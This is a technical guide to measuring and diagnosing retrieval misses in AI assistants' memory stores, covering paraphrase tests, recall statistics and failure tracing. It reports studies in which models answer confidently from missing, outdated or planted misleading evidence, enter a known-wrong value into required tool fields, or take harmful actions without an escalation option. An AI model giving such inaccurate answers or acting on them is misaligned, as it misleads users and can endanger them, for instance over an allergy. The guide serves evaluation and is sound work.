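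Embedders differ most in how well they handle typing errors. On MS MARCO, misspelling one word lowered Contriever's score by about 42%, while the general-purpose embedders built from language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6–12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are also built from language models but specialize in reasoning, lost about 27%. Larger embedders handle misspellings better. On Google users' questions, the loss fell from 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder to 10.1% for the 8-billion one. The gain from size was smaller and less consistent for paraphrases. Switching to a newer or larger embedder may therefore fix most of the problem with typos but leave much of the problem with rewording. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also found that embedders which give high similarities to random pairs of texts lose more when a synonym replaces a word. However, training one embedder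 to spread its vectors out did not make it more robust, so high similarity between random texts is useful only as a warning sign.

Store size can outweigh all of these effects. In a second experiment in *User as Engram*, again with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, each of 20 simulated users had 34 facts and 20 indirect questions. Li added other simulated users' facts to each store until it held 1,000. The questions stayed the same, but the share whose top 3 results contained every needed fact fell from 62% to 9%. All the users' facts followed the same templates, so a search for the user's doctor also matched facts about many other people's doctors. A real person's store is less repetitive, but it still has some repetition, as the hay-fever example showed.

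Published figures therefore cannot replace a test of one's own store. The usual memory benchmarks cannot either, because they tend to place the needed memory close to the question, as *Keep It InMind* found.

### Choosing the facts and writing the questions

Start with a frozen copy of a real store, because a live memory system may save the test questions as new memories and later retrieve them. Draw facts from it at random. If people choose the facts, they tend to pick memorable ones with distinctive words, which are the easiest to find. (It is also possible to predict, when the system stores an entry, that it will be hard to find, which the section on storage repairs covers.)

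The test set should label each fact by type, such as a health matter, a preference, an event or a named person, so that no type dominates unnoticed. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reworded stored memories and searched them with a simple method that compares three-letter sequences. The method kept about 65% of its advantage on memories about cloud services, such as "aws" and "azure", but its advantage collapsed on memories about software tools, such as "git" and "docker", a difference that a single average would have hidden.

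The next step is to mark the target memory for each fact, which takes some care because extraction can split one remark into several entries. He et al. found cases where one entry with necessary evidence ranked far behind the others. If the answer needs two entries, both are targets, and the question counts as found only when both are in the top-k. If two entries each give the full answer, finding either is enough.

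For each fact, the test includes one question that keeps the stored wording and several that reword it in different ways. The table shows these questions for "Cashews put me in hospital, so I never touch them." The last two columns give invented results from a search of a larger store, and the scoring section below explains the margin.

| Type of wording | Question | Content words shared with the memory | Rank | Margin at k = 10 |
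|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored wording | "Did cashews put me in hospital?" | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.31 |
| Synonym | "Did cashews land me in A&E?" | 1 of 3 | 2 | +0.14 |
| Other register | "List my dietary restrictions." | 0 of 3 | 9 | +0.01 |
| Broader term | "Do I have any food allergies?" | 0 of 2 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Indirect request | "Can I have some of this trail mix?" | 0 of 2 | 40 | −0.12 |

Results are best reported separately for each type of question. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), the dense retriever's score fell by 11.6% on conversational questions and 9.9% on semi-technical ones, but rose by 3.0% on strings of keywords. The average, a loss of about 6%, matches none of the three. The order of difficulty also depends on the search method. SPLADE, a lexical method with learned word weights, lost only 2.3% on the conversational questions but 14.2% on the semi-technical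 ones.

People should write at least some of the questions without seeing the stored text, or they will borrow its words. It works better to give them a situation, such as "You are about to eat somewhere new and want to know if there is anything you should avoid." Real questions from the system's logs are better still, where privacy rules allow. A language model can write most of the questions, provided that someone compares them with the human ones to check whether their wording stays too close to the stored text.

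If the team also tunes the system on these questions, it needs a second set that stays unseen until the end. In the legal-case experiment, the improved retriever was trained further and then found 87.6% of targets with wordings from its training set, but only 77.8% with new wordings. The unimproved version found 80.9% with the new wordings, so the improvement did not carry over to them.

### Limiting the words that question and memory share

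A question can look like a paraphrase and still repeat the one word that makes the memory easy to find. A tester can measure this with a simple ratio:

overlap = content words of the question that also occur in the target memory / content words of the question

Content words are those left after removing "the", "do", "my" and similar words. Reduce them to their stems first, so that "allergic" matches "allergy".

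*What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, found that word overlap between a question and its target poem strongly predicted whether the search succeeded. The study modelled which of 502 questions found a known poem, using word overlap, the length of the question and the poem, the presence of names and the similarity of rival poems. For each of ten search systems, some lexical and some dense, word overlap accounted for 59–85% of what the model could explain. The researchers then reworded the same questions and kept the target fixed, which is the right way to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the target. In 79 questions that quoted a poem, a co-author replaced the quoted words by hand, keeping any names and about the same length.

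A cap of one-third on overlap is a reasonable starting point, though no study has established it. The cap admits every question in the cashew table except the one in the stored wording. But people do use names. Someone who remembers a Kangoo will ask about the Kangoo, and a test that bans the name would make lexical search look worse than it is in practice. The test should therefore have one group of questions in which names may stay and another in which the cap applies to every word, with results reported separately.

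### Checking that the meaning survived

If rewording changes a question's meaning, the search is right not to find the target, and the test records a false miss. A tester can use the standard from Cao and colleagues, who treat a rewrite as keeping the meaning if a person would give the same correct answer to both versions. They discarded rewrites whose similarity to the original was 0.7 or less, measured with the embedder MPNet-v2. People then checked a sample of 250 and judged that 94.67% kept the original answer.

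The similarity filter works poorly for a memory test. It removes the most distant rewordings, which are most likely to cause misses, and it can let through a rewording that reverses the meaning, as the test of opinions in the previous section showed. It is better to use people for this step, or a language model with people checking a sample. Automatic paraphrasing does make mistakes. For example, one of the tools in the April study by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues turned a question about King, a character in the game *Tekken*, into one about "the King of Tekken".

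The opposite error is counting a miss when another memory answers the question. A tester can catch this by deleting the target from a copy of the store, running the question again and having someone read the top 10 results. If that person can still answer, the memory that supplied the answer is also a target. For the cashew question, it could be a forgotten entry such as "Told the dentist about the nut allergy".

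### Running the search and scoring it

Run the search without the answer model. A strong answer model can guess around a miss and a weak one can waste a hit, and Li's 60–75% shows how hard it is to separate the two afterwards. Ask the system for the full ranking if it will give one, or at least for several hundred results. For each question, log:

- the rank of the target and its similarity to the question
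- the similarities of the competing memories down to rank k + 1
- whether a similarity cut-off or a recency adjustment changed the outcome
- the embedder and its version, the number of memories in the store, the index settings and the date

If the system uses hybrid search, the test should log the target's rank in the dense, lexical and merged lists.

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the target is among the top k:

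recall at k = questions whose target has rank k or better / all questions

For the cashew fact alone, recall at 10 is 3/5, or 60%, and recall at 25 is 4/5.

Averages of this kind hide facts that work for most wordings and fail for one. A user with a nut allergy needs the system to find it however the question comes out. So compute recall on each fact's worst wording too, which counts a fact only if the search finds it under every wording:

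worst-wording recall at k = facts found under all their wordings / all facts

The cashew fact scores 0 here. Worst-wording recall can be far lower than plain recall. If each of five wordings succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, a fact passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the same facts fail under every wording, worst-wording recall is also 90%. Real stores should fall between these two cases, and a large gap between the two measures means that search success depends more on the wording than on the fact. Adding wordings can lower worst-wording recall but never raise it, so a comparison between two systems is fair only if both are tested on the same wordings.

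Rank does not show how close a target came, and for that the log needs a margin:

margin at k = similarity of the target − k-th highest similarity among the other memories

The margin is positive when the target is in the top k and negative when it is not. In the six-memory store from earlier, the cashew sentence had a similarity of 0.41 and the third-best of the others had 0.47, so its margin at k = 3 was −0.06. In the cashew table, the question about dietary restrictions succeeds, but the target is at rank 9 with a margin of only +0.01, so two more remarks about diets could push it out. Narrow successes like this are worth counting separately. Margins are comparable only between questions put to the same embedder.

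### Controls

A recall of 78% is hard to interpret without controls. Four controls take little extra work because they reuse the same questions or the same log.

The first wording to test is the stored one. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) reports a test of memory search for coding agents in which every method ranked the right memory first for all 24 questions in the original wording. On paraphrases, lexical search and a fixed hybrid did worse, which a test using only the original wording would have missed. Questions in the stored wording are still a useful baseline. If the search misses a target even when the question repeats the stored words, rewording is not the cause, and the tester should look for a mislabelled target, a failed write or an index fault. Where the system rewrites facts on storage, the tester should also ask in the user's original words. If "Kangoo" was stored as "car",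 a question about the Kangoo may fail even though one about the car passes.

Repeating the test with a larger k shows how far the missed targets have fallen in the ranking. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, typos reduced Contriever's recall by 22.2% at 5 but only 12.0% at 100, so many of the passages that fell out of the top 5 were still in the top 100. If the log records full ranks, this check needs no new search. A larger k, or a second model that re-sorts a shortlist, might recover a target at rank 14, but a target at rank 3,000 needs a different repair.

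Exact search, described in the previous section, separates misses caused by the index from those caused by the embedder. Both April 2026 studies of embedders built from language models used exact search, so the index caused none of the losses they found.

The last control tests the effect of store size. Adding random text is too easy a test, because off-topic entries rarely rank above the target memories. Adding other people's facts, as Li did, is probably too hard. A better method for a mature store is to keep all the target memories, remove a random 90% of the rest and run the questions, then repeat with 70% removed and with nothing removed. The trend gives an estimate of how recall will change as the store grows. If recall at 10 goes from 93% to 86% to 78% as the store grows from 500 to 1,500 to 5,000 entries, there is no reason to expect it to stop at 78%.

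### How far to trust the percentage

Suppose a tester samples 200 facts, writes one rewording for each and finds the target in the top 10 for 156 of them. Recall at 10 is 156/200 = 78%. Another sample of 200 facts from the same store would give a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval shows how different it might be. The Wilson formula suits proportions like this one. For a proportion p from n questions, with z = 1.96:

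interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.78 and n = 200, the centre is (0.78 + 0.0096)/1.0192 = 0.775 and the half-width is 0.0582/1.0192 = 0.057, so the interval runs from about 72% to 83%. Halving its width would take about 800 facts. Smaller samples give wider intervals, such as Li's 74% to 97% for a result of 27 out of 30.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for test questions that are easier than real ones or for a store that will double in size next year.

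If you test each fact with several rewordings, the formula gives too narrow an interval because results for the same fact are correlated. A fact that competes with twenty similar memories, for example, will tend to fail under most of its wordings. If you write five wordings for each of 200 facts and the search succeeds on 780 of the 1,000 questions, the formula with n = 1,000 gives 75% to 80%. But if the correlation between two wordings of the same fact is 0.5, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333 independent ones, and the interval is about 73% to 82%.

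Nobody needs to know the correlation in advance, because resampling by fact accounts for it:

1. From the 200 facts, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some facts appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each fact drawn, include the results for all its wordings.
3. Compute recall on this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results, and take the values 2.5% from each end as the interval.

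The same procedure works for worst-wording recall. If the facts come from several users, the procedure should draw users and include all of each user's facts, since one person's store may be much harder than another's. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory for agents, gives both kinds of interval for the same result. On 115 items, paraphrasing the questions lowered the score of a lexical lookup by 0.187. The interval for that drop was 0.144 to 0.226 when grouped by item, and 0.138 to 0.233, about 15% wider, when grouped by persona (the simulated user).

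Grouping matters more when there are few facts. Li's 75% is 48 of 64 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives an interval of 63% to 84%. If the four wordings of each fact always succeeded or failed together, the result would be 12 successes in 16, and the interval would be about 50% to 90%. The right width is somewhere between the two, and this uncertainty is another reason not to plan around the 75%.

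A team can compare two versions of a system by running both on the same questions and looking at the ones where they disagree. For example, a new embedder might raise the total from 156 to 166 out of 200. If it found 14 targets that the old one missed and lost only 4, the chance of a split at least that uneven between two equally good versions would be about 3%. That is evidence of a real gain, even though the confidence intervals for the two totals overlap. If it found 40 and lost 30, the total would rise by the same ten, but the chance would be about 28%, and the team would be replacing one set of misses with another.

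Results for each type of wording need the same caution. If the tester divides 200 facts among five types, each type has only 40 questions, and a recall of 31/40 has an interval of about 62% to 88%. Writing a question of each type for every fact gives 200 questions per type and makes the comparison fair, because each type covers the same facts.

It is also worth reading the 44 misses one by one, alongside the entries that outranked the target. He and colleagues sorted late-arriving evidence into three patterns, two of which are easy to spot this way. In one, unrelated material surrounds the fact, such as a cashew allergy in the middle of a long profile. In the other, the system has reworded the fact and lost the match. If 30 of the 44 misses are buried in long profiles, the problem is probably how the system writes its entries, and a better embedder may not help much.

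## How a missed fact becomes a wrong answer

After a retrieval miss, the user sees only the reply, which may be harmless or dangerous. In the cashew example at k = 3, the answer model has only the memories about hay fever, the nephew's egg allergy and spicy food. Asked "Do I have any food allergies?", it could reply in any of these ways:

| What the answer model does | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Says it has no record | "I don't have any food allergies on record for you." |
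| Hedges | "Possibly. Allergies seem to run in your family, so a test may be worthwhile." |
| Answers from a competing memory | "Yes, you're allergic to eggs." |
| Answers from general knowledge | "Probably not. Most adults have none." |
| Gives an incomplete list as complete | "Yes, shellfish." |

The last reply assumes that the user also once mentioned a shellfish allergy, in plain words that the search can find.

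Only the first reply is an abstention, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. "I have no record of a food allergy" and "You have no food allergies" differ by a few words, but a cook could safely act only on the first. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example of this mistake in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They asked a document-search system how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

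### Real replies after a failed search

The error traces in *MemFail* (May 2026) record the memories each system retrieved and its reply. Garg and colleagues wrote five sets of test conversations, each designed to make a particular stage of a memory system fail, and ran them on Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. GPT-5-mini generated the answers for every system, so differences in the scores came from the memory systems. It also classified the errors, and it chose the right type 98.4% of the time on 100 human-graded examples.

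In one conversation, Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a coastal resort far from there. The search returned a memory that she writes to the teacher "only during certain visits to places" and another that she keeps a stack of postcards. GPT-5-mini replied, "Maybe — she does sometimes, but not every trip." That is a sensible reading of the two memories, but the right answer was no. The store held enough information to recover the hometown condition, and the search did not return it.

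In another case, the model answered from a competing memory. Eldon dances a private victory jig after the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. The search returned two true memories, one about the guildmaster's rare thumbs-ups and one about apprentices teasing Eldon for his modesty, but missed the one about the jig. Asked whether Eldon would dance after a thumbs-up, the model wrongly said it was unlikely because he is modest.

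A user had claimed that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles. When the system later retrieved nothing, the model used general knowledge and answered San Francisco. Garg and colleagues class this as a storage fault, but a failed search leaves the answer model without the stored fact too. General knowledge can also hide a failed search. When asked about the colour of blood exposed to air, a model answered correctly even though the system had retrieved only an irrelevant memory about fortune cookies. General knowledge can't hide a miss on the cashew question, because no training text covers this user's allergies.

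One test set focused on incomplete lists. Each of its 100 items spread two to five preferences, such as a liking for fedoras, beanies and bucket hats, over separate conversations. The question then required all of them, such as which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. Most systems failed to retrieve the full set. StructMem, which stores facts as a graph, did very badly, while Mem0 did well. Retrieving more memories helped on this test but made little difference on tests where the system had already lost details when storing them.

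A missing fact can also lead to a wrong comparison. Leung and colleagues asked whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence. Their system found the passage giving Price's eight years but ranked it too low to pass to the model. The model named Torres, with four years, even though its reply also stated that the context did not mention Price's sentence.

A wrong reply can also cause later errors. If the system saves the conversation, it may store "User has no food allergies", which will match the next question about allergies better than the cashew sentence does.

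### What decides between an abstention and a wrong answer

Telling a model to abstain does not always work. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (December 2025), Wang, Ma and Kumar tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on blocks of Wikipedia pages that BM25 had ranked highly for a question, but that did not include the page with the answer. The prompt told the model to reply "Answer not found in the given context" when the answer was missing, but the model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct refusal, did not significantly improve the result.

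Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and some blocks may have contained the answer on a page that nobody had labelled, so the 54.3% figure is weak evidence about current models. Another result from the same experiments is more likely to hold for newer models. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the lowest-ranked blocks first, it had to refuse 3.8 blocks on average before reaching the right page, compared with fewer than 0.5 in the usual order, and its accuracy fell considerably. An agent that searches repeatedly faces the same problem, because each failed search is another chance to accept a wrong answer.

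*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, August 2026) compares text that merely lacks the answer with text that supports a wrong one. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, uses 500 questions from Natural Questions, which collects questions from Google users, and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. BM25 and the embedding model BGE-small-en-v1.5 together ranked the passages, and three small models received five passages per question.

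In the "missing" condition, all five passages ranked highly but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one was the correct passage with its answer changed, and the other four lacked the answer. For a question about who sang a song, the edit replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the biography unchanged. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The model should have abstained in both conditions.

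The table shows how often each model answered those 532 questions, first without guidance on abstaining and then with a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

| Model | Questions | Missing, no rule | Missing, with rule | Misleading, no rule | Misleading, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Natural Questions | 26.7% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | HotpotQA | 3.0% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 13.6% |
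| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 3.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 3.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 19.4% |

The rule tells a model to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer. With it, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing (Setiawan reports a maximum of 3%, or 1% on the questions in the table). When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were right. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the average answer rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%. A passage with the wrong name still contains enough information to answer, so it satisfies the rule.

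The rule also made the models answer less often when the evidence was good. With five correct passages, they answered 79.3% of questions, compared with 91.7% without the rule, and nearly half of the answers they no longer gave had been right.

When evidence was missing, the rate of wrong answers was 54.3% in one study and 3% or lower in the other. One possible reason is that Gemini 1.5 Pro received long blocks of whole Wikipedia pages, which contain more text that could be mistaken for an answer than five passages do. Another is that GRAB-RAG required every reply to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", which made the choice explicit each time. Neither study tested these explanations.

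### How much a competing memory resembles a planted passage

Competing memories in a personal memory store can have an effect similar to that of planted false names, even though nobody planted them. The spicy-food memory doesn't answer the allergy question, so it belongs with the missing evidence in GRAB-RAG. The nephew memory is closer to a planted passage because it names a food allergy, but the wrong person's. An outdated memory about the user is closest because it gives a fluent but wrong answer about the right person and subject. The wrong-answer rate after a miss probably depends on which kind of memory reaches the prompt, so neither the 3% nor the 74.3% applies to memory systems in general.

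*MemFail* offers some evidence that a model can answer from memories about the wrong person. About half the questions in one of its test sets ask about a person whom the stored profile does not describe. With a larger k, more profiles of other people entered the prompt. GPT-5-mini sometimes said it did not remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. This seems to have been uncommon, since all four systems did well on these questions.

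GRAB-RAG may understate the problem for memory systems because its questions ask for a name, a date or a number, and the HotpotQA sample excludes yes/no questions. People often ask a memory system yes/no questions, and a model can answer "no" without any supporting passage. In the cashew example, the model may treat the lack of any mention of a food allergy as evidence that there is none.

Relevant text can also make it harder for a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when a question rests on a false assumption. One memory method in *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) passed relevant evidence directly to the answer model, but abstention did not improve because the evidence could lead the model to answer a question it should have rejected.

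### Newer models abstain more, if they can

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested larger and newer models in June 2026. A note from an earlier conversation kept a wrong total, such as $55, but not the item prices needed to recalculate it. The user then said that one of the subtotals was wrong and asked for a recheck. The answer model receives the same kind of prompt as it would after a retrieval miss, with a plausible wrong value but without the needed facts, although in this case the prices were no longer stored anywhere.

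Grok 4.3 abstained on all 96 trials when the note was blank, but gave a wrong total on 57% of them when the note contained the wrong total. Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong total on 17% of trials with the wrong note. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 abstained with both notes. Because GPT-4o mini is a small model and still abstained, Kwon concluded that abstention depended more on the vendor's training than on model size.

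Models probably abstain less often after an ordinary miss, because Kwon's user had warned the model that the figure was wrong, and someone who asks about food allergies gives no such warning.

### From a miss rate to a number of wrong answers

A miss rate alone does not determine how many wrong answers users receive. That also depends on how often the model answers after a miss and how often those answers are wrong:

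wrong answers from misses = questions × miss rate × share of misses answered × share of those answers that are wrong

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions whose answers are in the store, and the search misses the target for 200 of them. The model answers 120 of those 200 (60%) and abstains on the other 80. Of the 120 answers, 114 (95%) are wrong and 6 are right. The table varies the other rates and keeps the 95% error rate fixed.

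| Miss rate | Share of misses answered | Wrong answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 114 | 6 | 80 |
| 10% | 60% | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| 20% | 3% | 6 | 0 | 194 |
| 20% | 74% | 141 | 7 | 52 |
| 20% | 100% | 190 | 10 | 0 |

The 3% and 74% come from GRAB-RAG, and the 100% represents a system that gives the model no way to abstain. A more cautious model abstains where it would have answered wrongly, which is usually safer. But a user whose target memory was missed still almost never gets the right answer, and only a lower miss rate changes that.

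The model also makes errors when the search succeeds. If it is wrong on 5% of the other 800 questions, that adds 40 wrong answers. In the first row, 154 of 920 answers are then wrong, or about one in six. With the cautious model in the third row, 46 of 806 are wrong, or about 6%, but the system refuses 194 questions whose answers are in its store.

Questions that need several facts fail more often. If a question needs three memories and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Of 1,000 such questions:

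- 729 get all three memories
- 243 get two
- 27 get one
- 1 gets none

So in about nine out of ten failures, the model has two of the three facts. This case is the most likely to produce a convincing but incomplete answer, such as one that lists two of three allergies.

The misses may not be independent, as with several wordings of one fact, so the search could find all three memories for anywhere from 70% to 90% of questions. If a question needs six memories and the misses are independent, the search finds all six only 53% of the time.

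Some questions can be answered only by combining a chain of memories. Garg and colleagues stored three separate facts: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. They then asked what he ends up doing on the kind of afternoon he adores. The search found only the first fact, because the other two share little with the question. The correct answer was that he posts cheerful photos, but the model, given five options, chose "back up files".

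### When the search misses during an update

Many systems also search the store before adding a new fact, to find old entries that a language model should update. If the search misses the outdated entry, the model can't update it, and the system stores the new fact alongside the old one.

Suppose a user's memory store contains "Cashews are my usual afternoon snack." A year later, the user says, "I had a bad reaction at the office party, and the allergist says no tree nuts from now on." The two texts share almost no words, and the search may miss the snack memory and return memories about parties and doctors. The store then keeps the old memory unchanged alongside the new one. If the user later asks what to pack for a long flight, the snack memory may well rank above the allergist's advice.

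*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedder in November 2026 to measure the effect of such misses on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. One common method overwrites a stored statement when a new one is similar enough. When every statement used full names, the current value ranked first for 85.9% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 51.3%.

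Some of that drop occurred because the final question used the full name, which matched the short form less well. To separate the effects, Murshed tested a version that always replaced the correct old fact. Its score fell from 97.9% to 82.7%. With short names, the ordinary method scored 31 points lower than this version. A short name is a mild rewording compared with the allergist example, so real conversations may be harder.

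ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new one and has a language model keep, rewrite or delete each of them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions for 150 facts, the current value ranked first for 95.3% of questions with full names but 71.3% with short ones. The outdated full-name entry was often not among the five, so the model could not edit it. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention.

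Systems can also replace a fact that is still true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health and then overwrote the allergy when the user caught a cold.

An old fact can cause a wrong answer even when the search also returns its replacement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (October 2026) tested 74 questions about invented facts that had an earlier and a later version. The answer model received four numbered statements and an instruction that higher-numbered ones replace lower ones. With the newest version and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly. When the old version took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value.

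The old values often matched real-world knowledge, so training may explain part of the preference for them. For example, one memory named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. The experiment deliberately put both versions in the prompt, so it shows the harm from an outdated memory but not how often an update fails to find the memory it should replace.

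In a related test by Poikarayil and colleagues, retrieving more text with BM25 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% at 64 tokens to 32% at 512, although the newest statement was present every time. In Murshed's tests, showing the date of each statement raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3% when the newest statement was ranked first and older versions were among the other results.

An update may also need to find and fix conclusions that the system drew from the old fact. From the snack memory, the system might have concluded "User can share the office trail mix", which resembles the allergist's advice even less than the snack memory does. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the researchers corrected a source fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed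 the conclusion.

### When the missed fact belongs in a tool call

An assistant that calls tools uses memories to fill in arguments, such as a date or a delivery address. Suppose the user with the cashew allergy asks the assistant to order lunch for a conference. If the search misses the allergy, the assistant may enter "none" in the order form's field for dietary restrictions. The caterer receives a complete and valid form, and the user may never see a reply they could correct.

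*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested this situation with 400 requests that left out values from earlier conversations. A request might refer to "that flight" or to a usual preference. The embedder was BGE-M3, and the answer models were from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers scored the arguments with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of supplied values that are right with the share of required values that the model supplied.

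| Memories given to the model | F1 for arguments |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Best search tested (hybrid, k = 5) | 30.7 |
| Exactly the right ones | 53.8 |

Perfect retrieval would therefore have raised the score by about 23 points. Even then, the models failed to use many of the memories they had. The model chose the right tool 73.8% of the time with no memories at all, so its calls looked more competent than these scores suggest. Retrieval misses were the largest type of error even in the stronger memory systems. When the user had never specified an argument, the models also tended to invent a plausible value instead of using the tool's default.

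A required field makes a wrong value more likely because the model cannot leave it blank. Kwon repeated the experiment with the wrong total but made the answer a required number, as many tool arguments are. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that had abstained in ordinary text now entered the old total: GPT-5.4 in 72% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 81%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 100%. With a blank note, none of them entered that number, so it must have come from the note. When the field also accepted "INSUFFICIENT", all four abstained again.

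Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks through tools. When the newest models had a tool for escalating the case, they used it and took a harmful action at most 7% of the time. The open models and GPT-4o mini took the wrong action in 78% to 96% of cases even with the tool. Without it, three of the four newest models also took the wrong action, and only Claude Opus 4.8 refused. In the lunch order example, the model can abstain if the dietary field accepts "unknown", but it has to guess if the field requires a diet from a list.

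## Finding out whether a wrong answer came from a miss

When the caterer receives a form with "none" under dietary restrictions, nothing on the form shows what went wrong. The system may have failed to store the cashew remark, to find it or to use it. Each fault needs a different repair. Three checks on the failed answer, done in this order, tell them apart:

1. The store check: was the fact in the store when the user asked?
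2. The prompt check: was it in the text that the answer model received?
3. The hand-over check: does the answer model get the question right when someone gives it the fact?

The store and prompt checks follow the questions that Garg and colleagues use to classify faults. The hand-over check is an experiment, and it is needed because the answer can be wrong for another reason even when the fact is missing from the prompt.

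The first step is to confirm that the answer is wrong. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had five members of their team review failures of four memory systems on public benchmarks. Of the 230 cases they labelled, 67 had a faulty question or reference answer, and in 3 the language model that marked the answers had rejected an acceptable one, so about 30% of the apparent failures were faults in the test. One reference answer, for example, gave a basketball player six wins when the conversations supported only five. In a live system, a user may similarly be sure they mentioned something when they never did.

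### Is the fact in the store?

The first step is to find the needed fact in the original conversation and write it as a sentence, including the detail that matters, such as "Cashews put the user in hospital". The next step is to read the stored entries and look for that fact. A person can do this for a small store. For a larger one, a language model can read the entries in batches, since 5,000 one-sentence memories come to only about 100,000 tokens.

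A tester who looks for the fact with the system's own search can mistake a retrieval miss for a storage fault, because a reworded fact that the search cannot find looks as if it was never stored. Deng and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, HaluMem, for testing storage this way. A keyword search can also miss a stored fact, because the extracting model may have replaced the keyword. If entries carry a date or a link to their source conversation, filtering by those is safer.

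The check also needs a copy of the store from the time of the question, or a log of every write with its date, because the store may have changed since. A user who gets a wrong answer often replies with something like "I told you I can't eat cashews!", and the system may store that. Anyone who inspects the store the next day will then find a clear statement of the allergy that was not there when the assistant failed.

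If the fact is missing from the memory store, the wrong answer did not come from a retrieval miss, and the write log should show whether the system skipped, rewrote or deleted the fact. If the stored entry has lost its critical detail, the fault is also in storage, even if the search missed the entry too. If the store holds the full fact, the next place to check is the prompt.

### Did it reach the prompt?

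Finding out whether a wrong answer came from a miss requires the exact text sent to the answer model, so the system has to save that text with every answer. A list of search results is not enough, because a similarity cut-off, a reranker or a length limit can remove a memory after the search has found it. Deng and colleagues traced some failures in EverMemOS, a memory system that reranks its results and can search a second time, to the reranker leaving the target memory out of the final ten results.

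People and language models both judge relevance too generously once they know the answer. Yuan and colleagues gave their judge, a language model, the correct answer along with each retrieved memory and asked whether the memory could directly help produce it. In the earlier example, Amara writes to her teacher only from her hometown, and the search returned a memory saying that she writes "only during certain visits to places". A judge who knows the answer is her hometown will consider this memory helpful, but a reader without the answer could only guess. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, one memory judged relevant is enough to attribute the wrong answer to the answer model rather than the search.

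There are two ways to avoid this. One is to list every fact the answer requires before opening the prompt, then check whether the prompt contains each one, counting it as a miss if only two of three are there. The other is to give the prompt to someone who has not seen the answer and ask them the user's question.

The judge should not see the system's reply either, since a confident wrong reply can bias how it reads the evidence. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) withheld the reply for this reason, but showed the judge only the memories that the answer model had cited. A model that overlooks the cashew sentence will not cite it, so the judge will wrongly conclude that the sentence never reached the model.

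If the fact was in the store but not in the prompt, retrieval missed it. The controls from the section on testing can then narrow down the cause. Exact search can reveal an index fault, and the full ranking can show that k was too small. If the search finds the memory only when the question uses the stored wording, rewording is the cause.

### Does the model answer correctly when given the fact?

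The first test is to rerun the saved prompt unchanged several times to see how often the model gets it right by chance. In the second, the target memory replaces the lowest-ranked memory in the prompt. In the third, the model gets only the question and the target memory. The second test is unnecessary if the fact was already in the original prompt.

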